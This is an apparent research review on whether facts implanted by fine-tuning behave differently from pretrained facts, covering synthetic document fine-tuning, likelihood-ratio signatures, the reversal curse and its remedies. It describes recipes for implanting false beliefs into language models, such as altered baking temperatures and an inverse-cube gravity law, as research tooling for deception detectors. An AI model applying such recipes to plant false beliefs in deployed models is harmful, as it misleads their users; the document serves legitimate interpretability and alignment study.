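# Behavioural signatures that separate fine-tuned knowledge from pretrained knowledge

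## Pretrained facts, fine-tuned facts, and what would tell them apart

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it in phases. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and picks up most of its knowledge of the world. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of text or examples, usually to shape the model's behaviour, though it can also add facts. An implanted fact is a claim, true or false, that someone deliberately adds to a model after pretraining.

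Researchers have reported that models handle facts learned late in training differently from those learned early. A model may recall a late fact in only one direction, or fail to combine it with other facts. It may learn an unfamiliar fact slowly, and hallucinate more once it has learned it. It's unclear how much of this comes from lateness, because late and early facts also tend to differ in how often they appear in training and in how many wordings, and those differences might explain all of these effects.

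### How a sentence becomes a change in weights

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The model reads the first five words and gives "Paris" some probability $p$. The loss is $-\log p$, which is large if the model found "Paris" unlikely. The training program then computes the gradient, which shows how each of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) would have to move to shrink the loss, and it takes a small step that way:

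$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\big[-\log p_{\theta_t}(\text{Paris}\mid\text{The capital of France is})\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. (Real optimizers add momentum and other refinements.) The fact is stored only as a change in the weights, not as a separate entry under "France". This change makes "Paris" more probable, ideally also after wordings that were not in the training data.

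Much of the relevant change seems to occur in the network's feed-forward layers (MLPs), which *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) describes as the primary site of knowledge storage. A common view is that they act as associative memories, taking in a pattern that represents the subject and producing one that points towards the attribute. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) cautions that knowing where a fact is stored doesn't explain how the model retrieves it when asked a question.

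Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model stores facts during pretraining. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, a model with public training data and intermediate checkpoints, and resumed pretraining, inserting a passage about something fictional, such as the fortieth government of Mars, every 100 steps. Some passages appeared ten times word for word, some ten times with new wording each time, and some only once. After each exposure, the log probability of the right words jumped, then fell as the model trained on other text. A fact accumulates if the model sees it again before the gains from earlier exposures have faded.

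They measured the size of the jump, which they call effectivity, and the share of the gain that survives $t$ steps after the last peak, which they call retainability:

$$R(t)=\frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t}-\ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}}-\ell_{\text{before}}}$$

with $\ell$ the log probability of the target words. Verbatim repetition gave bigger jumps and faster forgetting, and ended up at about the same level as paraphrase. Paraphrase, meanwhile, nearly closed the gap between completing the training sentence and completing a reworded one.

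Effectivity neither improved nor clearly declined between models that had read 170 billion tokens and models that had read 1.5 trillion. So within pretraining, a fact doesn't seem harder to learn because it comes later. This is only weak evidence against the idea that fine-tuned facts differ because they are learned late, since the facts tested here were still surrounded by ordinary pretraining text and learned under pretraining settings, and fine-tuning usually removes both.

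### What changes between the phases

The obvious difference is the amount of training text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in mid-training (an intermediate phase) and 45 billion in post-training (the final tuning phase). Implanting a single fact takes far less text still. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used about 20 million tokens per fact on a model from the Llama 3 family. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) puts that family's pretraining corpus at about 15 trillion tokens.

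A single fact, though, can appear more often in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Those 20 million tokens made up 40,000 documents, all making the same claim, while an obscure pretrained fact may have appeared on only a handful of web pages. Some experiments show the model an implanted fact a few times and others show it very often, so a result from one kind of experiment may not hold for the other.

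Training data can vary in wording independently of its volume. A well-known fact appears on the web in passing mentions, jokes and tables, and is stated in both directions ("A is B" and "B is A"), whereas a fine-tuning set may use a single template. Slocum and colleagues held the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed only the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. Greater variety barely changed performance on direct questions but greatly improved it on questions that required the model to use the fact elsewhere. Researchers therefore need to rule out repetitive training data before attributing such a failure to the fact being learned late in training.

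The learning rate also differs between pretraining and fine-tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the main pretraining schedule of the largest model peaked at $8\times10^{-5}$ and decayed to $8\times10^{-7}$ over 1.2 million steps. Fine-tuning restarts at a much higher rate than that final value. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used $6\times10^{-5}$; *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports $5\times10^{-5}$; and Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, settled on $3.5\times10^{-5}$. This is a loose comparison because the models differ and all three recipes use LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. But the rate alone can change what a model learns. Sutradhar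 and Roger trained a model to accept a false fact only when a tag in its prompt contained that fact. The model learned this condition at $6\times10^{-5}$, but at two and four times that rate it also asserted the fact without the tag.

Fine-tuned facts also differ from pretrained ones in timing, because the model learns them last. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six batches of made-up names, one after another, and found that its internal states reflected the order. A simple classifier could tell names in the first batch from names in the last with about 90% accuracy. All six batches were the same kind of fine-tuning data, so this trace marks recency rather than the difference between fine-tuning and pretraining. Longer training on a batch also made it appear more recent, so the measure mixes recency with exposure.

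The boundary between pretrained and fine-tuned facts is getting less clear. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trains on synthetic documents after pretraining and before alignment fine-tuning, so the facts in those documents could be classed as either.

### Ways of adding a fact late

The simplest method is to fine-tune on question-answer pairs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with nonsense names and trained on four pairs about each person, with questions such as when that person was born. Another method is to fine-tune on short statements of the form "A is B", perhaps with some paraphrases. According to Slocum and colleagues, most fine-tuning approaches to knowledge editing work at this sentence level.

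Direct weight editing skips ordinary training. AlphaEdit, the editing method Slocum and colleagues tested, treats a weight matrix as a lookup table in which the internal pattern for a subject is the key and the object is the value, and it computes a change that attaches a new value to the old key. This suits single-fact edits, such as replacing Paris with Rome as the capital of France, better than narratives. Slocum and colleagues had to split each story into one-sentence claims, and the edited models often learned one aspect of the story without a coherent version of the rest.

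Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) implants a fact by fine-tuning on many machine-written documents that take it to be true. Slocum and colleagues, building on an earlier pipeline by Wang and colleagues, go about it like this:

1. Write a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact holds, with background and consequences. One of their examples is a world where bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.
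2. Have a language model list types of document that might exist in that world (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then specific ideas within each type. The numbers get large. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes 11 key facts, 75 types per fact and 40 ideas per type, which makes 33,000 ideas.
3. Have the model write the documents. Sutradhar and Roger also vary the register, the length and the stance, so that some documents state the fact outright while others assume it or mention it in passing.
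4. Critique and revise each document once. Consistency with the universe context and clear restatement of the fact helped a lot here; realism mattered much less.
5. Put a marker tag in front of every document, leave the tag out of the loss, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without this, the model drags the fact into unrelated conversations.
6. Fine-tune on the mixture with the same next-token loss as in pretraining.

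Belief in the fact typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. However, recipes differ in ways that bear on the results, and two papers that both use the term "SDF" may describe quite different training mixtures. Højmark and Scheurer found that their models could state an implanted fact when asked but ignored it while working on a task. To make the fact more intrusive, they dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages too.

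### Looking inside a model

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of network that processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer does part of the computation and passes its result to the next. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 80 layers.

For each token, each layer passes on a list of numbers called activations. The list has 8,192 numbers in that same model and is written $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,j}$ for layer $\ell$ and token position $j$. Unlike weights, which stay fixed from one prompt to the next, activations exist only while the model is processing a particular text. A representation is the pattern of activations a model produces for a word, an entity or a statement.

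A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from activations. It typically computes $\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)$, a weighted sum mapped to a number between 0 and 1. *What happens when you train models on false facts* explains that a truth probe amounts to a direction in activation space that separates true inputs from false ones. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations. Showing that the model uses it requires a further experiment, such as pushing the activations along that direction and seeing whether the model's judgements of truth change.

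Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A model that can't combine two facts internally may still be able to combine them by writing down the first, reading it back, and looking up the second. Chain of thought can also show where a fact came from. When Sutradhar and Roger's model was given a false fact in its prompt, it sometimes attributed the claim to "the provided facts" before going along with it.

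### Why anyone needs to know

Researchers implant knowledge largely because it gives them a model whose contents they know. A method for reading what a model knows has to be tested on cases where the answer is already known, and ordinary models don't provide these. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe this problem for deception detectors in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Testing a detector requires examples labelled as honest or deceptive, and the right label depends on what the model believes. They think implanting the belief helps less than it appears to, because finding out what a fine-tuned model believes is much the same problem as finding out what any other model believes. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* doubts that models have crisp beliefs to find. It describes them as having a collection of belief-like tendencies, which makes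 choosing a measurement the core difficulty.

Findings from such models apply to ordinary ones only if implanted knowledge resembles ordinary knowledge in the respects that matter. Otherwise, a method may pass its test only because it detects that the knowledge was implanted. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that SDF can approximate adding the same data in pretraining, and points to natural experiments in which models picked up behaviour from their pretraining text in a seemingly similar way. But *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins. Settling this requires a way to measure how strongly a given behaviour separates fine-tuned facts from pretrained ones.

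### A signature is a likelihood ratio

Take some behaviour $B$, say failing a certain kind of question about a fact. How much does seeing $B$ tell an observer about where the fact came from? The standard answer is the likelihood ratio:

$$\mathrm{LR}(B)=\frac{P(B\mid\text{fine-tuned})}{P(B\mid\text{pretrained})}$$

The observer multiplies the prior odds that the fact came from fine-tuning by this ratio to get the new odds. A signature is a behaviour that is more common for facts learned in fine-tuning than for comparable facts learned in pretraining, so its ratio is above 1. If the ratio is 1, even a striking behaviour gives no evidence about where the fact was learned.

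Suppose a model fails on 90% of implanted facts and 30% of pretrained ones. Failure is then 0.9/0.3 = 3 times as likely for an implanted fact, so an observer who started at even odds that a fact was implanted moves to 3:1, or 75%, after seeing the model fail on it. Now suppose the model saw each implanted fact only a few times, while most of the pretrained facts were famous. If the experimenter instead picks equally rare pretrained facts and the model fails on 80% of them, the ratio drops to 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and the observer moves from even odds to only 53%.

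The implanted facts were the same in both comparisons. The original 30% was an average over rare and common pretrained facts. If one pretrained fact in five is rare and fails 80% of the time, and the other four fail 17.5% of the time, the average is 30%. Nearly all of the apparent signature was due to rarity.

Correct answers are also evidence, and in the fair comparison they are stronger evidence than failures. The model answers correctly for 10% of the implanted facts and 20% of the rare pretrained ones, a ratio of 0.5, so a correct answer lowers the probability that a fact was implanted from 50% to 33%. A starting probability of 50% is also generous. If one fact in a thousand is an implant, a ratio of 3 raises the probability only from 0.1% to 0.3%. Multiplying the ratios of several signatures together is valid only if the behaviours are independent once the fact's origin is fixed. If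 rarity drives all of them, a second failure adds little evidence to the first.

### What a control has to match

A matched control is a pretrained fact comparable to the implanted one in number of exposures, variety of wording, direction of statement and plausibility. Each of these is hard to match, and a few other differences also matter.

1. Number of exposures. The experimenter knows this for the implanted fact. For the pretrained fact, someone has to find every mention in the corpus. *LMEnt* (2025) supplies a pretraining corpus with annotated entity mentions and models trained on it, because its makers regard locating the mentions as a prerequisite for studying how knowledge forms. With an unpublished corpus, an entity's popularity is a rough proxy at best.
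2. Variety of wording, including the type of text. A fact from one question template and a fact from a thousand web pages differ in more than date.
3. Direction of statement. If the fine-tuning text always names A before B, the control should be a pretrained fact that the corpus states mostly in that order.
4. Plausibility. An implanted falsehood competes with whatever the model learned before; a pretrained truth mostly doesn't. In the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, the probability that the untouched model gave to the false answer predicted how well implantation would work, with $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures.
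5. Prior familiarity. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model as it learned the identifier codes of medical terms. The best predictor of fast learning was partial knowledge that the pretrained model already had but couldn't reliably produce. The same term may be half-known to one model and new to another, so nobody can match on this by looking at the facts alone.
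6. Learning rate and recency.

Recency is hard to separate from fine-tuning, because fine-tuning by definition comes after pretraining. An experimenter can weaken the link by training on other text after implanting the fact, or by inserting the test fact into a pretraining run, as Chang and colleagues did. Neither fully separates them. After Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained for 30 more passes over all six batches shuffled together, their classifier still distinguished the first batch from the last with about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

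### What a signature is a signature of

Some signatures are properties of individual stored facts. One-way recall and failure to combine facts may be among them, because they can hold for one fact but not for another in the same model, and an experimenter can test for them by comparing the two. The recency trace in *Fresh in memory* also belongs in this group, since it varies from name to name.

Slow learning is different because it is a property of the training process. It shows in the training curve, and a test of the finished model may miss it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* points out that two models can reach similar final accuracy through different mixtures of early memorization, late acquisition and loss of facts they previously got right.

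Other signatures, such as increased hallucination, affect the whole model and appear on inputs unrelated to the implanted fact. Minder and colleagues found a very clear case. They ran random web text through models before and after narrow fine-tuning, took the difference in activations $\mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}$ on the first five tokens, and averaged it over 10,000 texts. Adding that average to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated prompts. Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning set mostly removed the effect, which suggests that it came from the training set being so uniform. Sutradhar and Roger found that after ordinary SDF on a single fact, their models lost much of their ability to tell real entities from invented ones. Højmark and Scheurer saw one of their models trail off into gibberish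 in 2% to 10% of responses.

A whole-model effect also affects pretrained facts in the same model, so it raises both the numerator and the denominator of the likelihood ratio and can push the ratio towards 1. Detecting the effect requires comparing the fine-tuned model with an untouched copy, and doing so shows only that someone fine-tuned the model, not which of its facts were implanted.

### What "shallow" means

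People often explain the reported signatures by saying that implanted knowledge is shallow. Here, "shallow" means that the model can repeat the knowledge, but the knowledge is poorly connected to the representations the model uses for related facts and tasks. A model with a shallow version of the cake fact would answer "450°F" when asked, but would still write a recipe or estimate how fast bakery ovens wear out as it did before fine-tuning.

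Connectedness and fragility under challenge are separate properties, and a fact can have both. Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive system prompt could get a model to apply a false fact widely, including in estimates several steps removed from it, but that the same model often gave the fact up when an opponent argued against it. One of their SDF models used an inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, then marked the law as false when they asked it to critique a text that asserted the law.

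A shallow fact is also not necessarily easy to remove. Retainability measures ease of removal by how much further training it takes to lose the fact. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, forgetting depended on factors such as verbatim repetition and batch size, and it also affected facts injected during pretraining, so quick forgetting alone doesn't show that a fact was fine-tuned.

The remaining sense is "stored in a different place", for instance in other layers or in a small, separable part of the weights. A result from Slocum and colleagues suggests that a small, localized change can still be more than superficial. They shrank the LoRA correction to rank 1, the smallest possible, where $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. One pass over the 40,000 documents then worked much worse than with their usual rank of 64, but after ten passes the model held the implanted beliefs strongly.

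## The reversal curse: facts that can be recalled in only one direction

The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to produce A when asked about B. After fine-tuning on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", a model can say who Daphne Barrington is, but it can't name the director of "A Journey Through Time". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, named the effect and defined it strictly. If $d$ is a description, $n$ the name that training attached to it, and $n_r$ a random name, then, chance differences aside,

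$$P(n\mid d)\;\le\;P(n_r\mid d)$$

This claim is stronger than saying that reverse questions are hard. A model with a weak reverse link would give the right name a small advantage over other names even when it answered wrongly, so it would not have the curse by this definition.

### The original experiments

Berglund's team had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions and paired them at random, so the facts could not have appeared in the pretraining data. Thirty facts always appeared with the name first, and thirty with the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, as a hint that such facts can be stated in either order. Each fact had 30 paraphrases for each order in which it appeared. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes and asked them about the one-order facts in new wordings.

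The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name for 96.7% of prompts about description-first facts and the right description for 50.0% of prompts about name-first facts. Exact matching is harder to satisfy with a long description than with a name. In the reverse direction, the model scored 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively.

For the name-first facts, Berglund and colleagues also compared the log probability of the correct name with that of a random name. They tested four model sizes, with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the twelve runs. The correct name had a slightly lower average log probability in eleven runs, but all twelve used the same 30 facts, so this is probably due to the particular names used.

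The reversal curse persisted when researchers varied the learning rate and batch size, switched to Llama models, rewrote the facts as questions and answers, or enlarged the training set to 40,000 documents with 100 paraphrases per fact. It also appeared with instructions. Models that had read "Answer [question] with [answer]" answered over 80% of the questions correctly, while models that had read "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]" answered less than 7% correctly.

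GPT-3 models of every size could reverse a statement almost without error when the prompt contained it along with three worked examples. The reversal failure is specific to facts that a model has to recall from its weights.

### Why next-token training produces it

The loss for a text is the sum of the losses for its tokens. If each name is a single token, the loss for "A is B" is

$$-\log P(A)\;-\;\log P(\text{is}\mid A)\;-\;\log P(B\mid A\ \text{is})$$

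The first term makes A more likely at the start of a text. The second makes "is" more likely after A. Only the third links the two entities, by making B more likely after A. Answering the reverse question requires a high $P(A\mid B\ \text{is})$, which is not in the sum. Training could still raise that probability as a side effect, so a full explanation must also cover why it doesn't.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) suggest an explanation in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. A model starts processing the words it has already read in its bottom layers, and works out the details of the next word in its top layers. Training adjusts how the lower layers represent George Washington when his name opens a sentence, and how the top layers produce his name when it comes last. These layers have different weights, so changing one set doesn't directly change the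 other.

The same separation appears even with a single layer. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that stores its associations in one matrix, where each entry measures how strongly an input token favours an output token. The weight from Alice to Bob and the weight from Bob to Alice are separate entries. The paper proves that training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the first but leaves the second equal to the weights from Bob to every other wife in the data, so the model gives all the wives the same score when asked for Bob's wife. The proof fixes the attention weights and assumes idealized embeddings, so it shows how the curse can arise but does not establish that large models work this way.

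Small models can learn inverse relations, such as "father" and "son", and still struggle to recall facts in reverse. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested the alternative explanation that models don't grasp such relations by training small models from scratch on invented families. For some families, the text said only that A was the father of B. Under good training conditions, the models could still say who the son of A was more than 95% of the time, so they had learned how the two words relate. That question runs from A to B, like the training sentence. When the question gave B and asked for A, accuracy dropped substantially.

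### Whether facts from pretraining escape it

If the next-token loss causes the curse, pretraining should produce it too, since it uses the same loss. The best-known figures for pretrained facts come from a second experiment by Berglund and colleagues. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they then asked it to name a child of each parent, it succeeded for only 33%. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

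Invented facts learned in fine-tuning failed in reverse about 100% of the time and the celebrity facts 67% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly $1/0.67 \approx 1.5$. An observer who started at even odds that a fact was implanted would raise that probability to 60% after seeing a reverse failure.

Even that is probably too high, because the two tests differed in ways that make the pretrained facts look easier to reverse. GPT-4 got ten tries at each question and needed only one right answer, while GPT-3 got one try. The celebrity pairs included only facts that GPT-4 had just recalled in the forward direction, which selects for well-known ones. Most importantly, the invented facts appeared in only one order, but nobody counted how often the web puts the parent before the celebrity. GPT-4's later training may have made the pretrained facts look harder to reverse by teaching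 it to avoid questions about private individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

A better control is a fact that a model learned early, from text that presented it in only one order. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested such facts by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's name first, then six facts such as birth date, university and employer. They also trained the models on reverse questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was near zero, even when the question listed all six facts and asked only for a first name.

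Varying the wording of the training text didn't help models answer reverse questions. In one version, each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled, and models answered forward questions almost perfectly but still failed on reverse ones. A further test with larger models and up to 50 times as many people gave the same result. Accuracy on reverse questions rose only when the pretraining text put some of the facts before the person's name. So repetitive fine-tuning data doesn't explain the reversal curse, though it can explain other failures of implanted facts.

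These small models were trained only on biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4, a large model trained on ordinary text, on *Pride and Prejudice*, whose sentences nearly always appear in the same order. GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. The failure rate in the reverse direction was therefore 99.2% for these pretrained sentences and 100% for the fine-tuned facts, a ratio of about 1.01. Reciting a whole sentence is a different task from naming a person, but the rates are too close for reversal failure to be much of a signature of fine-tuning.

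Grosse and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using influence functions, which estimate how much a given training text changes the probability of a given output, without retraining the model. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the texts that most influenced a pretrained model consistently mentioned the office before the name. To rule out prior knowledge, they repeated the test with an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. Sentences that put Pfaff's name first had much less influence, and deleting the office from them made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. In a 52-billion-parameter model, putting the Mandarin before the English also cut a text's influence on English-to-Mandarin translation by at least a factor of ten. However, the method approximates training only near the final weights and could miss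 slower ways of generalizing across word orders.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points to the uneven distribution of facts to explain why the curse is surprising in models trained on much of the web. Common facts appear often enough to turn up in both orders, which hides the problem. Many others appear rarely or only once, and therefore in one order. These can include facts about famous people, such as who a celebrity's mother is.

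### The form of the question

Whether a fact counts as irreversible also depends on how the tester asks about it. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and compared open questions with four-option multiple-choice questions. When the training facts put the name first, the models gave the right name for a description 0.3% to 3.9% of the time on open questions and 65% to 78% of the time on multiple-choice questions.

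For description-first facts, the models named the right person in 85% to 94% of open questions. When the same questions offered four names to choose from, they scored only 22% to 31%, about the 25% expected from guessing.

Lin and colleagues attribute both results to a tendency to start from names. When they asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in 70% to 100% of cases. Chat models that had not been fine-tuned on the invented facts did the same with real celebrities, so the tendency predates the new facts. A model that starts from names could recall the description for each name it is given and check which one matches. This works for name-first facts but fails for description-first facts, because the model never learned to get from the name to the description. Neither longer training nor training on similar multiple-choice questions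 removed the problem.

On this account, a model that succeeds at multiple choice is mostly using forward recall on the candidates it is given. Its success shows that it can use the fact, but not that the reverse link exists. Testing implanted facts with open questions and pretrained facts with multiple choice would therefore produce a large difference that had nothing to do with training.

Chain of thought can get around the curse in a similar way. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could identify the Bible verse before a given one by writing out the given verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the text for the new number. This works because Bible text on the web has numbers both before and after the verses, whereas the sentences of *Pride and Prejudice* are not numbered.

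### Training on reversed text

The most direct remedy is to put B before A in the training data. Golovneva and colleagues automated this by cutting each text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens, reversing the order of the chunks but not the words within them, and training on both versions. The reversed text isn't normal English, but it trains the model to predict A from B.

They tested this both in fine-tuning and in training from scratch, which allows a cleaner comparison than the celebrity figures do. The fine-tuned facts were about invented celebrities, each introduced name first. The facts learned from scratch came from the invented biographies, and the question gave all six facts about a person and asked for their full name.

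| Phase in which the model learned the facts | Ordinary text only | With reversed chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (Llama-2 7B) | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Training from scratch (small model) | 0.0% | 99.8% |

The facts and models differ between the rows, so small differences would mean little. But the order of the text accounted for nearly all of the difference in results, and the phase of training had no visible effect. The method also helped with real facts, although less. Given a parent's name and ten tries, a 1.4-billion-parameter model pretrained partly on reversed text could name the celebrity 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a model trained with the same amount of computation on twice as much distinct text.

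Recall closely follows what the model practised predicting. Reversing text word by word barely helped with the celebrities the model was fine-tuned on, because it also reversed their names. Keeping names intact raised the reverse score on name-first facts to 89.7%, but left it at 6.0% on description-first facts, where the answer is a long phrase that the reversal still scrambled. A model that could name a person from all six facts still scored 0.0% when given only the birth date. In the reversed biographies, the name came after all the facts, so the model had learned to predict it from the whole set.

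Synthetic document fine-tuning uses documents varied enough that they probably put A before B in some places and B before A in others. If so, facts implanted this way should show little of the reversal curse. A researcher could check this by removing every document that uses one of the two orders and training a second model on the rest. A correct reverse answer would be strong evidence against an implant written in only one order, but no evidence against an implant written in both.

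### The Identity Bridge

Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that models of this kind cannot perform a reverse search at all unless the reversed fact is in the data. Ma and colleagues challenge that. They add sentences that carry no new information, which they call an Identity Bridge. To teach a model that Alice's husband is Bob, they train it on three statements, phrased as questions and answers:

1. The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
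2. The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
3. The name of Bob is Bob.

They then ask who Bob's wife is. With 100 randomly matched couples, a one-billion-parameter Llama model answered about 50% of these questions correctly, compared with about 0% after training on the forward fact alone.

A simplified version of their proof shows why empty sentences can matter. Take one couple and ignore the relation words. Let the columns of a matrix stand for the input (Alice, Bob) and the rows for the output (Alice, Bob), and let $x$ be the reverse weight, from Bob to Alice. Without and with the bridge, the matrices look like this:

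$$W_{\text{forward}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&x\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad W_{\text{bridge}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&x\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Many matrices fit the training data, and in this setting gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. For the first matrix that sum is $1+|x|$, which is smallest at $x=0$, so the model learns no reverse link. In the second matrix, the identity sentences fill in the diagonal. The sum is then about 2.24 at $x=0$ and exactly 2 at $x=1$, so gradient descent tends towards including the reverse link.

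In a real model the effect is fragile. The simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" never produced reversal. Accuracy was near 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but about 10% when they were three tokens long. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. It was 55% with a weight decay of 0.30 and 12% with 0.15. The model also partly learned the shortcut of copying the name in the question, which led it to answer that the wife of Bob is Bob.

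The method is also less of an exception than it appears. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" already makes Alice the word to predict in a sentence that refers to Bob by description. The model still has to infer that "Bob" and "Alice's husband" are interchangeable.

### What changes inside a model that can reverse

A third remedy changes the training task to masked training, in which the developer blanks out words and the model fills them in, so "A is B" can become "___ is B" with A as the answer. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) asked whether a model that has overcome the curse this way stores one fact recallable in both directions or two facts, one for each direction.

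The study compared two kinds of masking. One used a BERT-style model, which reads the words on both sides of a blank. The other gave an ordinary left-to-right model (Gemma-3 4B for the language tasks) a blanked copy of each sentence followed by the full one, so that the model had to restore the missing word as it predicted the full sentence. Most facts in training appeared in both orders, to teach the model that the relations were reversible. The test facts appeared only forwards, and models trained with standard next-token prediction scored near 0% on them in reverse.

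| Test facts | BERT-style masking | Left-to-right masking | Masking, but never predicting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols (trained from scratch) | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons ("femp are more dangerous than glon") | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows the crucial control, in which Coda-Forno and colleagues still blanked out B and the relation, but never A. Reversal disappeared in every case, so seeing the words on both sides is not enough unless the model is also trained to produce A.

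They also ran the opposite test on a BERT-style model, blanking out A and the relation but never B. The model then scored 0% on the forward question, although B was visible throughout training. This is good evidence for the loss-based explanation of the curse, because changing only which words the model had to predict produced the same failure in the other direction.

Just before the model outputs its answer, the feed-forward activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart. In the left-to-right model, activations for facts that shared an A were closer together than those for a fact and its reverse. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the model is about to output B in one case and A in the other, so some distance would be likely however it stored the fact.

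Their second measurement addresses part of that problem. Two representations can be far apart and still be connected by a regular transformation, as "king" and "queen" differ by roughly the same vector as "man" and "woman". They subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the forward fact, and trained a linear probe to distinguish these differences from those between unrelated pairs of facts. In the left-to-right model, the probe did no better than chance. In the BERT-style model, it could distinguish reversals from unrelated pairs, but largely not from pairs that shared the same A. The probe found no distinctive "reverse this" direction in either model, though a linear probe would miss a more complicated transformation.

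Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both models store the two directions as separate entries. A theoretical account of masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in blanks in any order, fits that reading. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that masking alone leaves something unexplained. Filling in "___ is B" teaches the model to find A to the left of B, while the reverse question wants A to the right. In their one-layer model, the support that B at position $j$ gives to A at the blank position $i$ is

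$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

where $Y_{A,B}$ is the stored link from B to A and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention that the blank pays to B. Only the attention depends on position, so practice with the blank on the left strengthens a link that the model can also use on the right. But the link from A to B is a different number, $Y_{B,A}$, and learning one does not supply the other.

So a model can pass reversal tests in both directions without a unified representation of the fact. This may not distinguish implanted facts from pretrained ones. Every fact in these benchmarks was new to the models, so the measurements don't establish whether a pretrained fact that a model recalls in both directions is also stored as two entries.

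## Combining a newly learned fact with another fact

Answering a two-hop question requires two facts, and the first gives the entity that the second is about. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from him to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts and doesn't appear in the question. The question uses both facts in the forward direction, so a model with the reversal curse could still answer it correctly.

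With chain of thought, the model can write down John Lennon's name first and then needs only one more fact to answer. Without it, the model has to look up both facts in a single forward pass (one pass through its layers).

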